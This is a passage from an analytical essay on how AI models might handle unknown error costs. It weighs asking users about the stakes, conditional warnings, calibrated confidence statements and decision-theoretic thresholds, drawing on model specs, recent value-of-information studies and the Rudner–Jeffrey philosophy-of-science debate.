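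OpenAI acknowledges a similar danger in the October 2026 Spec, warning in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz that a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants puts its own judgment in place of theirs. KIberblick reports that OpenAI also requires models to answer questions about their use of context fully and correctly. This helps only users who think to ask. In Mowshowitz's summary, models should work context into their replies silently or naturally where possible. That does little harm when a model remembers that someone is vegetarian, because the user can see a mistake in the recipe, but a mistake about stakes isn't visible in the reply.

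One remedy is for the assistant to state its assumption. In OpenAI's 2025 example, a user asks for popular colleges in Rochester. The model should list those in Rochester, New York, and offer to help if the user meant another Rochester; asking first was a violation. 日本時事新聞 describes a case in the 2026 Spec that involves memory. A user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. The model should check whether the user means to make an exception, and it would be wrong to order the cake without comment or flatly refuse.

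For the painkiller, the assistant could give the dose and add "if you are about to give this dose, check the label". Students can skip the warning, while carers will know it is meant for them. Suppose the warning leads carers to check often enough to prevent nine tenths of the harm, and students lose nothing. A carer's loss from a wrong answer then falls from 49 to 4.9, the average L from 5.8 to 1.39 and the threshold from 0.85 to 0.58. The assistant can use about the same threshold as if only 1% of askers were carers, without having to identify them. But if the assistant lowers its threshold and carers ignore the warning, each carer who gets an answer at a confidence of 0.7 loses 14 on average.

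The condition has to be specific to work. ChatGPT shows a general notice that users should check important facts, but it is the same for every reply, so it can't alert a carer to a particular risk. The warning about the label names the act that makes an error dangerous. It should also come before the figure, since a carer in a hurry may stop reading once he has the number.

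## Asking the user about the stakes

The carer knows he is about to give the painkiller to a child. An assistant that tries to work this out from his wording may get it wrong. It can instead ask, "Is this for study, or are you about to give the medicine?", which he can answer in two words.

The user knows how serious an error would be, and the assistant doesn't. A fixed tolerance ignores this information, and inference estimates it from what similar people tend to write, so both can fail a user who is unlike the others. Unlike inference, asking shows the user what information the assistant needs and ensures that a man and a woman who give the same reply get the same treatment. The assistant can also use the reply for later questions, so if the carer goes on to ask how far apart to space the doses, it doesn't have to ask him about the stakes again.

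### What a reply is worth

In decision theory, the value of information is the benefit of learning something before acting. Here it is the average outcome when the assistant knows who is asking, minus the average outcome when it doesn't. This example uses the same population as before, with nine students (L = 1) for every carer (L = 49), and leaves out hedging and any loss from declining.

An assistant that can't tell students from carers has a threshold of 0.85, so at a confidence of 0.8 it declines and gains nothing. If it learns who is asking, it still declines to answer carers, but it answers students, who each gain 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. Students are 90% of the users, so learning the stakes is worth an average of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 of a right answer per user.

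At a confidence of 0.9, the assistant would have answered everyone, for an average gain of 0.32. Once it knows the stakes, it still answers students but stops answering carers, who were losing 4 each. This raises the average gain to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the user's reply is worth 0.72 − 0.32 = 0.40. Carers are the ones who benefit from the question here, whereas students benefit when confidence is 0.8.

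The assistant should decline to answer at 0.4 confidence and answer at 0.99, no matter who the user is. Asking about the stakes has no value in either case, because the user's reply wouldn't change what the assistant does.

| Confidence | Average gain without asking | Average gain with the stakes known | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
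| 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0 |

The value is 0.9(2p − 1) when p is between 0.5 and 0.85, and 4.9 − 5p when p is between 0.85 and 0.98. It peaks at about 0.64 when p is about 0.85, where the assistant would do equally well by answering everyone or answering nobody.

The same reasoning applies to any number of user types. The assistant should answer everyone if its confidence is above the highest threshold among the people who might plausibly be asking, and no one if it is below the lowest. Asking about the stakes helps only when confidence lies between the two, and even then it may help little if the users are much alike. For example, if half the people who ask about a film have an error cost of 0.5 and the other half 1.5, learning which group a user belongs to is worth at most 0.125.

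The assistant has to subtract the user's effort in reading and answering the question from this value. If that effort is equivalent to 0.05 of a right answer, the assistant should ask when its confidence is between about 0.53 and 0.97. If its confidence is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, it would ask 44% of the time and gain 0.20 per request after subtracting the effort. A single threshold gained 0.07, and the two cues in the previous section gained 0.13. But the effort is measured relative to the benefit of the answer, so a few seconds of typing can outweigh the whole gain when someone is only idly curious.

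The assistant can also combine asking with inferring. At a confidence of 0.8, a question would add only 0.09 for someone who requests the calculation as well as the figure, because that person is almost certainly a student. It would add 0.24 for someone who mentions the bottle and 0.51 for someone who gives neither cue. If asking has a downside of 0.1, the assistant should answer the half of users who request the calculation and ask the other half about the stakes.

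Asking about the stakes is less valuable when the assistant can hedge, because hedging already gives carers some protection. With the illustrative payoffs from the first section and a confidence of 0.8, hedging to everyone gains 0.35 on average. Learning the stakes then adds 0.19, compared with 0.54 when the assistant can't hedge.

### Asking about stakes and asking about meaning

Most research on clarifying questions is about finding out what a request means, as when an assistant asks "Which Rochester?" An assistant can also ask "Will you act on this?" to find out how sure it must be before answering. The painkiller question, for example, is clear and has the same right answer for the student and the carer, but how sure the assistant must be depends on which of them is asking.

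A method for detecting unclear requests can therefore miss the cases where stakes matter. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) gives the same request to several language models, groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups, which measures how widely the answers are spread. It treats an entropy of 0.45 or more as a sign that the request needs clarifying. A separate model checks whether the request lacks essential information, and another model settles any disagreement between the two tests. This produces training data for a model that decides by itself when to ask.

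The cut-off of 0.45 is the same for every request, however much harm an error would do. If all the models give the same figure for the painkiller, the entropy is zero and the request looks clear, but models trained on the same web pages can all give the same wrong answer. A question about stakes might still be worth 0.54. A request for coffee shop recommendations would probably produce widely spread answers, and so high entropy, though a poor recommendation harms hardly anyone.

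Developers' published rules have the same emphasis. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to make the comparison above, weighing how bad a wrong assumption would be against the inconvenience of asking, and warned that trivial questions waste people's time. The spec's examples are about meaning or missing details. Someone who wants a Valentine's card for her husband should be asked about its tone and about him before the model writes anything. Someone who asks for the Giants' roster should be asked which team they mean, or given the San Francisco roster if the model's memory shows that they are a fan.

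OpenAI's example with the highest stakes is a blurry photo of a pill bottle. The user asks what the pill is for, and the model should ask for the name of the medication. OpenAI marked both "I can't answer that" and a guess that the pill was ibuprofen as violations. Asking for the name is a good response because it makes the assistant more confident in its answer, but it doesn't help the assistant judge how much harm an error could do. The assistant still doesn't know whether the user is about to swallow the pill or has just found it.

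OpenAI came closer to addressing stakes when it listed not knowing how the user might act on the information as one reason for a model to be uncertain. But the list is in the rule about expressing uncertainty, and the rule about clarifying questions has no example of asking what the user will do. Mowshowitz reports only that, under the October 2026 version, models should seek clarification as needed or offer safer alternatives.

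The experiments below also tested questions about facts, preferences and meaning, so applying their results to questions about stakes is an extrapolation. The same arithmetic applies, because unknown stakes can replace an unknown intention in the calculation, but a model that is good at asking which flight someone prefers may be poor at asking how a mistake would affect them.

### Calculating whether to ask

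In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that does this calculation before each question. They trace its guiding principle to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's 1961 book on decision theory.

The agent starts with a set of possibilities, such as 15 diseases that a patient might have, and a language model gives each one a probability. The agent uses these probabilities to calculate the expected reward of the best action available now. If a correct diagnosis earns 10 points and the most likely disease has a probability of 0.6, stopping now with that diagnosis has an expected reward of 6 points.

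The agent then drafts a few questions with a limited set of replies, such as yes or no. For each question, the language model predicts how a patient with each disease would reply. The agent weights these predictions by the current probability of each disease to get the chance of each reply. For each possible reply, it adds the imagined reply to the conversation, has the model estimate the disease probabilities again, and finds the best expected reward under the new probabilities. It then averages these rewards, weighted by the chance of each reply. The question's value is this average minus the value of stopping now, and its net value is that difference minus the penalty for asking.

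If any question has a positive net value, the agent asks the best one, updates its beliefs with the user's reply and starts again. Otherwise it stops asking and acts. Because it looks only one question ahead, it can miss a pair of questions that are informative only together.

Dong and colleagues tested the agent on a version of Twenty Questions with mixed stakes. The agent received a reward of 1 for identifying one of 100 animals and 10 for diagnosing one of 15 diseases, using real conversations between doctors and patients. The reported scores equal the total for ten animal games and one diagnosis, so the maximum is 20 before deductions for questions. The main comparison was with an agent that kept asking until its stated confidence reached a fixed threshold.

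With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 per question, the value-of-information agent scored 14.14, while the best tuned threshold, 0.9, scored 11.49. The value-of-information agent asked more questions in both games. It identified the animal correctly in 76% of games, against 59% with the threshold, and the diagnosis in 78%, against 65%. Some of that lead may come from the choice of thresholds. The reported settings for GPT-4.1 were 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the score was still rising at 0.9, so a stricter threshold might have done better. An agent that always asked 20 questions about the animal and ten about the patient scored 14.40, slightly more than the value-of-information agent. Asking that many questions makes sense when the penalty is very small, but at a penalty of 0.05 this agent's score fell to 6.00. The value-of-information agent then scored 9.07, and the best fixed number of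 questions, ten in each game, scored 8.30.

One pair of games shows how the stakes affect the value-of-information agent's decisions. In the medical game, the patient seemed 90% likely to have irritable bowel syndrome after nine questions, and an agent that stops at 90% confidence would have given that wrong diagnosis. The value-of-information agent kept going because it valued another question at 0.70, far above the 0.05 penalty for asking, and it settled on constipation after the thirteenth question. In the lower-stakes animal game, it stopped after eight questions, when it was only 55% confident, and correctly guessed an alpaca. The threshold agent needed 17 questions to reach the same answer.

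The averages for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fit this pattern. When the penalty for each question rose from 0.01 to 0.05, the agent halved its questions about animals, from 8.5 to 4.2 per game, but asked patients almost as many as before (7.0, down from 7.6). At higher penalties it asked too many questions. It beat the best alternative by 1.36 points at a penalty of 0.05 but trailed it by 0.90 at 0.10. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, when asking nothing would have scored 0. Poor calibration is one possible reason, since the models' probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals, and an agent with inaccurate probabilities will also misjudge how useful a reply would be.

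The method worked well for recommending flights, where GPT-4.1 got the same reward by asking 1.5 questions on average as by always asking four. In a simulated online shop, the method did little or no better than the best threshold.

In all these tasks, Dong and colleagues gave the agent the stakes (10 for a diagnosis and 1 for an animal). The agent asked about symptoms and fur, but never about the consequences of a mistake. The results are evidence that an agent can use known stakes to decide how much to ask. They don't show that it can discover the stakes by asking, which would require it to predict how carers and students reply to a question about their plans.

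### When users can correct the assistant

When an assistant misreads a request, it often learns of the mistake because the user objects. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system that accounts for this. Before each turn, REVOIR compares the value of asking with the value of acting immediately. If the user can reply to an action, the value of acting includes what the assistant would learn from a correction.

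The test of REVOIR used 2,000 ambiguous questions, each with several possible intentions behind it. A language model played the user. In one version the conversation ended with the assistant's answer, and in the other the user could reject the answer and explain what was wrong. When the system ran on Meta's small model Llama-3.1-8B and users could make corrections, REVOIR needed 3.6 clarifications per conversation, counting its questions and the user's corrections. A variant that aimed only to reduce uncertainty about the user's intention needed 6.9, and its answers were hardly better, scoring 0.58 for correctness on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.57 for REVOIR. An agent that asked until its uncertainty fell to a fixed level used 12 and gave worse answers than REVOIR.

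Of the methods that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared with this model, only REVOIR asked for fewer clarifications in total once users could make corrections. It calculated that asking is often no better than answering and waiting for an objection. Ordinary reasoning agents didn't make this calculation well on their own. At higher reasoning effort, GPT-5.4-mini asked for very few clarifications, apparently because it used the extra reasoning to compose its answer.

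REVOIR also did well when users couldn't correct it. On household tasks such as cooking breakfast for someone with unstated preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59% of those preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR.

The finding about corrections only partly applies to stakes. A user who meant Rochester, Minnesota, notices at once that the colleges are in New York, but a carer who believes a wrong dose is right can't correct it, so REVOIR's results don't support giving him the figure first. Declining first is safer. If the assistant explains that it isn't sure enough of the figure for use on a child but can offer an estimate for study, a student can reply that she is revising. In this population, only the carers would be spared a reply, so declining first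 would save more effort if most of the askers were carers.

### Users who don't know, or don't say

Free information can't make a good decision worse on average. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues proved a version of this well-known result for an agent that interprets each reply correctly and has the same actions available before and after the reply. An assistant may misinterpret a real user's reply, and then the proof doesn't apply.

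Some users don't know how serious an error would be. A carer may have no idea how much harm a double dose would do, so if the assistant asked him to rate it, he would mostly be guessing. But he does know whether he is about to give the medicine. The assistant can ask about his plan and supply what it knows about the drug. Asking about plans can still miss users whose plans change later, such as a student whose brother falls ill the next day.

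Others may overstate their stakes, perhaps hoping for a more careful answer. If a fifth of the students claim to be carers, the value of asking at a confidence of 0.8 falls from 0.54 to 0.43. Understating is more harmful, because a carer who claims to be a student gets an answer that leaves him worse off by 9 on average. If one carer in ten understates, the value of asking falls to 0.45. If six in ten do, asking has no value, and if more do, an assistant that believes the replies does more harm than one that never asks.

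Carers also have a motive to understate the stakes, because someone who discovers that "I'm about to give it" leads to a refusal may say something else next time. The assistant can weaken that motive by offering carers useful help, such as telling them where to find the dose on the label and when to call a pharmacist. Only studies of real users can show how often people misreport their plans or abandon a conversation because of a question.

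How much a question burdens the user is also uncertain, and two studies set penalties for it without measuring people. Dong and colleagues applied the same penalty to every question, although a tenth question probably annoys people more than the first. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used a word budget in their main question-answering test, with no penalty for short messages and a progressively larger one for longer messages. Under that rule, a user's two-word reply about an exam would carry no penalty, even if he resented having to explain himself.

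Asking about the stakes can also intrude on the user's privacy. A user who answers "Are you about to give this to a child?" may reveal that a child is ill. Dong and colleagues want agents to collect as little sensitive information as possible and to let users decline a question or continue without clarification. An assistant can respect this by treating silence as no information and returning to the threshold for an average user. It should not insist on a reply before offering any help.

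### When there is nobody to ask

An automated pipeline may have no user to ask. In one of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a developer wants a function translated from Python to JavaScript, with only code in the output. OpenAI labels asking where the code will run a violation. The approved reply assumes a common environment, Node.js, and states this assumption in a code comment.

A comment like this helps only if someone reads it, but the developer can answer a question about stakes when setting up the pipeline. If finding out what happens to a wrong entry takes effort worth 50 right answers, and the pipeline then processes 10,000 records, the effort per record is worth 0.005 of a right answer. That is far less effort than questioning a person each time, and one answer is enough if errors do roughly the same harm in every record. Until the developer replies, the assistant needs a preset tolerance.

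An agent that works overnight can still ask the user about the stakes, but it will have to wait until morning for an answer. In the meantime, it can do the parts of the task that are easy to undo and hold off on anything harder to reverse, such as a bank transfer.

### Answering while asking

An assistant can ask a question and still give an answer. In 2025, OpenAI advised its models to ask and begin preliminary work at the same time when feasible. It said they should usually attempt the request and mention what further information would help, unless a wrong assumption would have too serious consequences or the task was too unclear.

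Before asking what a question means, an assistant can fully answer the most likely reading. Doing the same before asking about the stakes is dangerous, because the user might act on a wrong figure, so the assistant can start with information that is safe for any likely user. If someone who could be a carer or a student asks for the maximum dose of a child's medicine, the assistant might explain that the limit depends on the child's weight and that the label or a pharmacist can confirm it, then ask whether the user wants an estimate for study. A carer has what he needs without replying, and a student gets her figure one message later.

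Instead of asking, the assistant can give the conditional answer from the previous section, which gives everyone the figure after a warning to carers to check the label. If the warning again prevents nine tenths of the harm, the average gain at a confidence of 0.8 is 0.52, almost as much as the 0.54 from knowing the stakes, and nobody has to reply. If asking reduces the gain by 0.05, the conditional answer is better as long as the warning prevents more than about 87% of the harm. If it prevents only half, the gain is 0.13, compared with 0.49 for asking. The warning can fail because a carer in a hurry can skip it and still read the figure, whereas he would have to answer a question before seeing the figure.

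## Stating the uncertainty and leaving the decision to the user

An assistant can give its answer with a percentage for its confidence, such as "400 milligrams, and I'm about 80% sure", and let the user decide whether that is sure enough. The assistant then doesn't need to know L. The student, whose threshold is 0.5, writes the figure down, while the carer, whose threshold is 0.98, reads the label instead.

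With nine students for every carer, the average gain at this confidence is 0.54. Asking about the stakes would gain the same amount before counting the user's effort in answering. The two gains are equal at every level of confidence, because each user applies the threshold that a fully informed assistant would have used for them. If confidence is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average gain is 0.23, compared with 0.20 for asking if answering takes effort worth 0.05.

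The user also doesn't have to reveal that a child is ill, and has no reason to understate the stakes to get an answer. The number stays useful when circumstances change. If the student's brother falls ill the next day, she can reconsider the 80% and decide it is no longer enough.

All of this assumes that the 80% is calibrated and that people act on it sensibly. A carer who ignores the number and gives the dose loses 9 on average. If six carers in ten do this, the gain disappears, and if more than about one in 18 do, asking would have been better. Experiments are needed to find out how people actually read hedges.

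### The dispute between Rudner and Jeffrey

Philosophers of science argued about the same policy in the 1950s. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, a scientist who accepts one must decide that it is probable enough. The probability required depends on how much harm a mistake would do. We would demand more confidence that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had asked themselves that question. He concluded that scientists make ethical judgements as part of their work and should make them openly.

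Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement, but denied that scientists should accept hypotheses. In his example, a test of a sample makes it probable that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. The probability may be high enough for a vet to inoculate pet monkeys but too low for a physician to inoculate children. Whether the scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis, either the vet or the physician gets the wrong advice. Using the strictest standard doesn't help, because it is too strict for everyone with less at stake.

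According to Jeffrey, the scientist can either give the vet and the physician the same probability and let each decide, or judge separately for each use whether the vaccine is safe enough. An assistant that infers the stakes or asks about them takes the second approach. Jeffrey thought scientists should supply probabilities, especially for scientific laws, which bear on too many different decisions for one standard to suit them all. A general-purpose assistant is in a similar position when thousands of people ask it for the same fact.

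Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.8 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.8, and so must have judged the evidence for it sufficient. Jeffrey answered that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he admitted that his view required a satisfactory theory of probability, would be hard to put into practice and did not resemble ordinary science. Physics books, he noted, list Maxwell's equations without giving their probabilities. He conceded that these difficulties might defeat his own proposal, but thought Rudner's would fail regardless.

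A small calculation answers part of Rudner's objection. Suppose an assistant can't tell whether its answer has a 70% or a 90% chance of being right, and finds both equally plausible. For a user with L = 3, acting on the answer is worth −0.2 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. The average is 0.2, which is also the value at exactly 80%. The two match for any L, so the assistant can report 80% without knowing the stakes. But the spread affects whether it is worth investigating further. Learning which figure is correct would raise this user's average gain from 0.2 to 0.3, and she can't learn that from "80%" alone.

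### Coarse terms

Advisers seldom report exact probabilities. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revived Rudner's conclusion by widening his assumption about how scientists must report their results. Even an adviser who never accepts or rejects a hypothesis has to turn her beliefs into the coarse terms that advisers use, and this requires a value judgement. Steele also strengthened Rudner's argument about stated probabilities by arguing that publishing a belief, unlike holding it privately, affects other people.

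The best-known coarse terms for probability come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. As Parker lists them in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, "virtually certain" means a probability of 99% to 100%, "very likely" at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, and "about as likely as not" between 33% and 66%. An adviser who can't tell whether a finding belongs just above or just below 90% has to risk either overstating or understating it, and which mistake is worse depends on what readers will do.

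The borders between the terms also help some users more than others. Take the earlier group of 100 users, who lose 1, 4, 19 or 199 if the answer is wrong. Suppose the assistant always picks the narrowest IPCC term that fits, and users know the scale and act on the midpoint of each band.

| Error cost L | Users in 100 | Average gain with exact numbers | Average gain with IPCC terms | Share of gain lost |
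|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 0.250 | 0.224 | 10% |
| 4 | 25 | 0.100 | 0.075 | 25% |
| 19 | 4 | 0.025 | 0.009 | 64% |
| 199 | 1 | 0.0025 | 0 | 100% |

Over the whole group, the gain falls only from 0.20 to 0.18, still twice the gain from the best single threshold. But the people with the most at stake lose the largest share, because the scale has no cutoff above 99%. Adding a term for 99.9% would help the last user and hardly affect the other 99, so whoever designs the scale has to decide whether helping one user justifies the extra term.

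Exact numbers can be falsely precise. Parker argues that climate scientists don't know enough to justify a probability of 0.38 rather than 0.37 or 0.39, and that broad ranges describe their knowledge more accurately. Some experts publish exact figures that they would not fully stand behind. Parker discusses a climate report that advised users to rely on its probability distribution only between the 10% and 90% levels, but acknowledged elsewhere that it had left out significant sources of uncertainty. An assistant that says "83%" may likewise be giving a more precise figure than its knowledge supports.

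Betz argues in *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013) that careful hedging can keep value judgements out of scientific advice. Scientists don't need exact probabilities to do this, because they can give a range, call something possible or plausible, or make a finding conditional on an acceptable error rate. Betz bases the ideal partly on personal autonomy, which suffers when people rely on findings that contain somebody else's moral assumptions. Respect for autonomy is perhaps the best reason for an assistant to state its doubt even when it could estimate the stakes fairly well. If it won't tell a carer a dose because it judges the risk too high, it makes a decision that belongs to the carer.

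The philosopher Heather Douglas, whom Betz quotes, objects that a statement of uncertainty may itself be inaccurate, and that dismissing this doubt as unimportant is always a moral judgement. Betz questions whether much risk of error remains once a claim is sufficiently hedged. Betz's point is convincing for "this is possible" but less so for "80%", which can be badly wrong. And the more an assistant weakens a claim to make it safe, the less it helps a carer who has to act on it.

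### Forecasting for an unknown user

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) examines how good a forecast must be when the forecaster doesn't know what people will do with it. In its model, a forecaster announces a probability of rain each day without knowing the user's payoffs. The user then takes whatever action would be best if the forecast were right. Her regret is how much worse she does than if she had relied every day on the base rate, the overall share of rainy days.

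Training a forecaster to do well on one average score doesn't protect every user. The Brier score, for example, averages the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower is better. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a forecaster who only says 0% or 100% is right 80% of the time. Her Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 of someone who always says 50%.

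For some users, rain without preparation is a disaster. One such user gains 0.9 on a wet day and loses 0.1 on a dry one if she prepares, but loses 0.9 on a wet day and gains 0.1 on a dry one if she doesn't. Preparing every day earns her 0.4 on average, while following the forecasts earns 0.3. The forecasts do worse for her because it rains on a fifth of the days with a forecast of 0%. If the forecaster had said 20% on those days and 80% on the others, she would have prepared every day and earned 0.4. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that no other single scoring rule of this kind solves the problem.

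Calibration protects every user, up to a limit. For each probability the forecaster uses, take the gap between the number of times the event happened and the number of times that probability implied, then add up the gaps. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a user whose payoffs lie between −1 and 1 has a total regret of at most four times this sum. If the gaps add up to 10 over 1,000 answers, the student's regret is at most 40, or 0.04 per question. The carer's payoffs run from −49 to 1, a range 25 times as wide, so his limit is also 25 times as high, at 1 per question, which is the value of a right answer. The guarantee covers any user whose loss from an error is finite, but users who lose more from an error need a better calibrated assistant to get the same protection.

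It also applies only to totals over many forecasts of yes-or-no events, such as whether an answer is right, and only to users who trust the forecast and act on it. The benchmark is modest, since an assistant that is right 70% of the time would meet it by attaching "70%" to every answer.

Tiny changes to forecasts can make the calibration error large without hurting anyone's decisions, so perfect calibration isn't strictly necessary. Kleinberg and colleagues instead proposed measuring the largest regret of any user with bounded payoffs, which they call the U-calibration error. They found a method that keeps the expected U-calibration error to the order of √T after T forecasts, whereas the ordinary calibration error must grow at least as fast as T^0.528 in the worst case.

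U-calibration is also practical to measure. The worst regret among users with a single threshold, like the student and the carer, is at least half the worst regret among all users. An auditor can therefore estimate the worst regret among all users to within a factor of two by trying every threshold from 0 to 1. Measuring U-calibration is harder when there are several possible outcomes, such as a list of diagnoses, because a forecaster can be well calibrated on each diagnosis and still mislead a user whose choice depends on several of them together.

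Related research uses a more demanding benchmark than the base rate. *Omnipredictors* (2021) defines a predictor that a developer trains once and users can then adapt to any loss in a broad class. For each loss, a simple conversion turns the predicted probabilities into actions that do almost as well as the best rule in some comparison class. According to *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* (2024), the conversion needs no further learning or access to the data. The decision-maker can therefore choose the loss after training, as *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) points out.

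Researchers have shown how to build omnipredictors efficiently for losses that are convex (bowl-shaped) and change at a limited rate, provided that the comparison class meets a basic condition for being learnable. The guarantee is only as good as the best rule in that class, and it applies to cases drawn from the same distribution as the training data. A chatbot doesn't get these guarantees by saying "80%", so somebody has to check how often it is right when it says that.

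### Faithful uncertainty

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reach the same policy by arguing that models can't tell their right answers from their wrong ones well enough to withhold only the wrong ones. A common measure of this ability is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and perfect judgment would score 1. Published results for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85.

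Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets 25% of questions wrong. To cut its error rate to 5% by declining to answer, the model has to discard 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 it still discards about 28%, and the share falls below 5% only when the AUROC reaches about 0.95. Yona and colleagues know of no method that reaches that level on such questions.

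They therefore propose to define a hallucination as a confident error, meaning false information without a suitable qualification, and to treat expressed doubt as a third path between answering and declining. If a calibrated model is 60% confident in each of 100 answers, declining them all loses 60 right ones. Hedging keeps them and presents the other 40 as hypotheses for the user to check. A hedged error isn't a hallucination under this definition, but it can be just as harmful. A carer who acts on a wrong dose does the child the same harm whether or not the answer was hedged, although a hedge gives him a chance to stop first.

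For the hedge to be informative, its wording has to match the model's internal uncertainty about that particular claim. Yona and colleagues call this faithful uncertainty, and they measure it in three steps:

- Put the same question to the model many times. Its internal confidence in a claim is the share of the repeated answers that don't contradict it.
- Have a language model read the reply and estimate, from the wording alone, how probable a reader would think the claim is.
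- Take the gap between the two figures for each claim, average the gaps over the reply and subtract the result from 1.

Suppose a model gives 1961 as a date of birth, and four of ten repeated answers contradict it, so its internal confidence is 0.6. If a reader would take "He was born in 1961" as certain, the gap between expressed and internal confidence is 0.4, and the reply scores 0.6. "Probably 1961, but I'm not sure" scores 1 if a reader would take it to mean 60% confidence.

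A model whose internal confidence is nearly always high could score well on this measure without ever hedging. Researchers therefore average the scores so that every level of internal confidence counts equally. On this average, 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to the model's confidence, and the best current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. They mostly sound sure even when their answers to the same question conflict.

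*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a similar pattern in earlier experiments. In one, models reported an average confidence of 94% in their explanations, regardless of quality. In another, models were less likely to explain probabilities when the scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. If that carries over to ordinary use, the carer will hear less about the assistant's doubts than the student does. Yona and colleagues see promise in better prompts, fine-tuning and adjusting models' internal representations. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) uses reinforcement learning.

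Even perfectly faithful wording would not be enough for the carer, because it reflects whether the model would give the same answer again, not whether the answer is true. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model can repeat a widely memorised misconception consistently and state it with confidence. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes", which only better knowledge can remove. If answers the model never contradicts are right 95% of the time, a carer who treats them as certain loses 1.5 on average (0.95 − 49 × 0.05). A developer can reduce this problem by checking how often answers at each level of internal confidence are right and having the assistant report that figure. The assistant would then describe an answer it gives ten times out of ten as "95%" likely to be right, not "certain".

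### Doubt in long answers

Yona and colleagues restrict their argument to short factual questions, but a reply about a painkiller may contain 20 claims. If each has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 36%. Telling the carer "I'm 36% sure of this reply" would be accurate but nearly useless, because he needs only one figure from it, and that figure may be among the least likely to be wrong. Attaching a percentage to every claim would make the reply unreadable.

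For long texts, Yona and colleagues suggest marking only the doubtful spots, such as a particular date or line of code. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* describes a stricter method, which splits a draft into separate claims, scores the uncertainty of each and removes the less reliable ones. Removing a claim amounts to declining a small part of the question. Both methods need a threshold, and the right threshold depends on how bad an error would be. If the assistant marks every claim below 90% confidence, it will flag the year a drug went on sale, at 85%, but not the dose, at 95%, even though a wrong dose could do more harm.

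An answer can be less certain than each of the claims it depends on. For example, the assistant may work out how much syrup to give from the recommended amount per kilogram, the number of doses a day and the strength of the syrup. If it is 95% sure of each and any mistake would make the result wrong, it should be only about 86% sure of the final volume. A warning about the syrup's strength three paragraphs earlier won't help a carer who reads only the last line, so the assistant should state how sure it is of the final volume next to that number.

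### When a doubt is worth mentioning

An assistant has to leave some doubts out of any reply, however long. Suppose reading a warning takes effort worth 0.05, and the assistant is 99% sure of a claim. If L, the loss from acting on the claim when it is wrong, is 49, acting on it is still worth 0.5 on average, so a warning would waste the user's time. If L is 199, acting on it loses 1 on average, and the user would want to know about the doubt. As Douglas's objection implies, an assistant that doesn't mention a 1% doubt has in effect assumed that L is below about 100. The developer can at least publish the rule for omitting doubts, so that users know how much doubt a claim without a warning may carry.

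Very uncertain guesses raise the opposite problem. A 30% guess is worth acting on only if L is below about 0.43, so neither the student nor the carer should use a dose labelled 30%. On average, the student would lose 0.4 by using it and the carer would lose 34. Some users may remember the dose but forget the percentage, and no students or carers gain anything from the guess to offset those losses. But someone trying to remember the name of a film can check a 30% guess in seconds. The case for offering a weak guess is therefore strongest when the user can check it easily and is likely to do so.

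### When the assistant has to act

An agent that pays bills or edits files can't act in proportion to its confidence. Jeffrey illustrated this with a frozen lake. Someone betting on the thickness of the ice can choose odds to suit his confidence, but a skater can't fall in only part of the way. Similarly, an agent that is 80% sure of an account number either sends the money or doesn't. It can report the 80% and wait for the user to decide, but that gives up the speed that made it useful.

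Yona and colleagues argue that an agent still needs a good sense of its own uncertainty, to decide when to search and how far to trust what it finds. Search agents now often look things up unnecessarily. But confidence alone doesn't settle when a search is worthwhile. If a search always finds the right answer and uses up effort worth 0.05, the agent should search whenever

(1 − p)(1 + L) > 0.05.

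If the penalty for an error, L, is 1, an agent can skip the search once it is 97.5% sure, but if L is 49, it has to be 99.9% sure. An agent that is 99% sure and has no idea what L is therefore can't tell whether to search.

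## Whether models adjust to an error cost they are told

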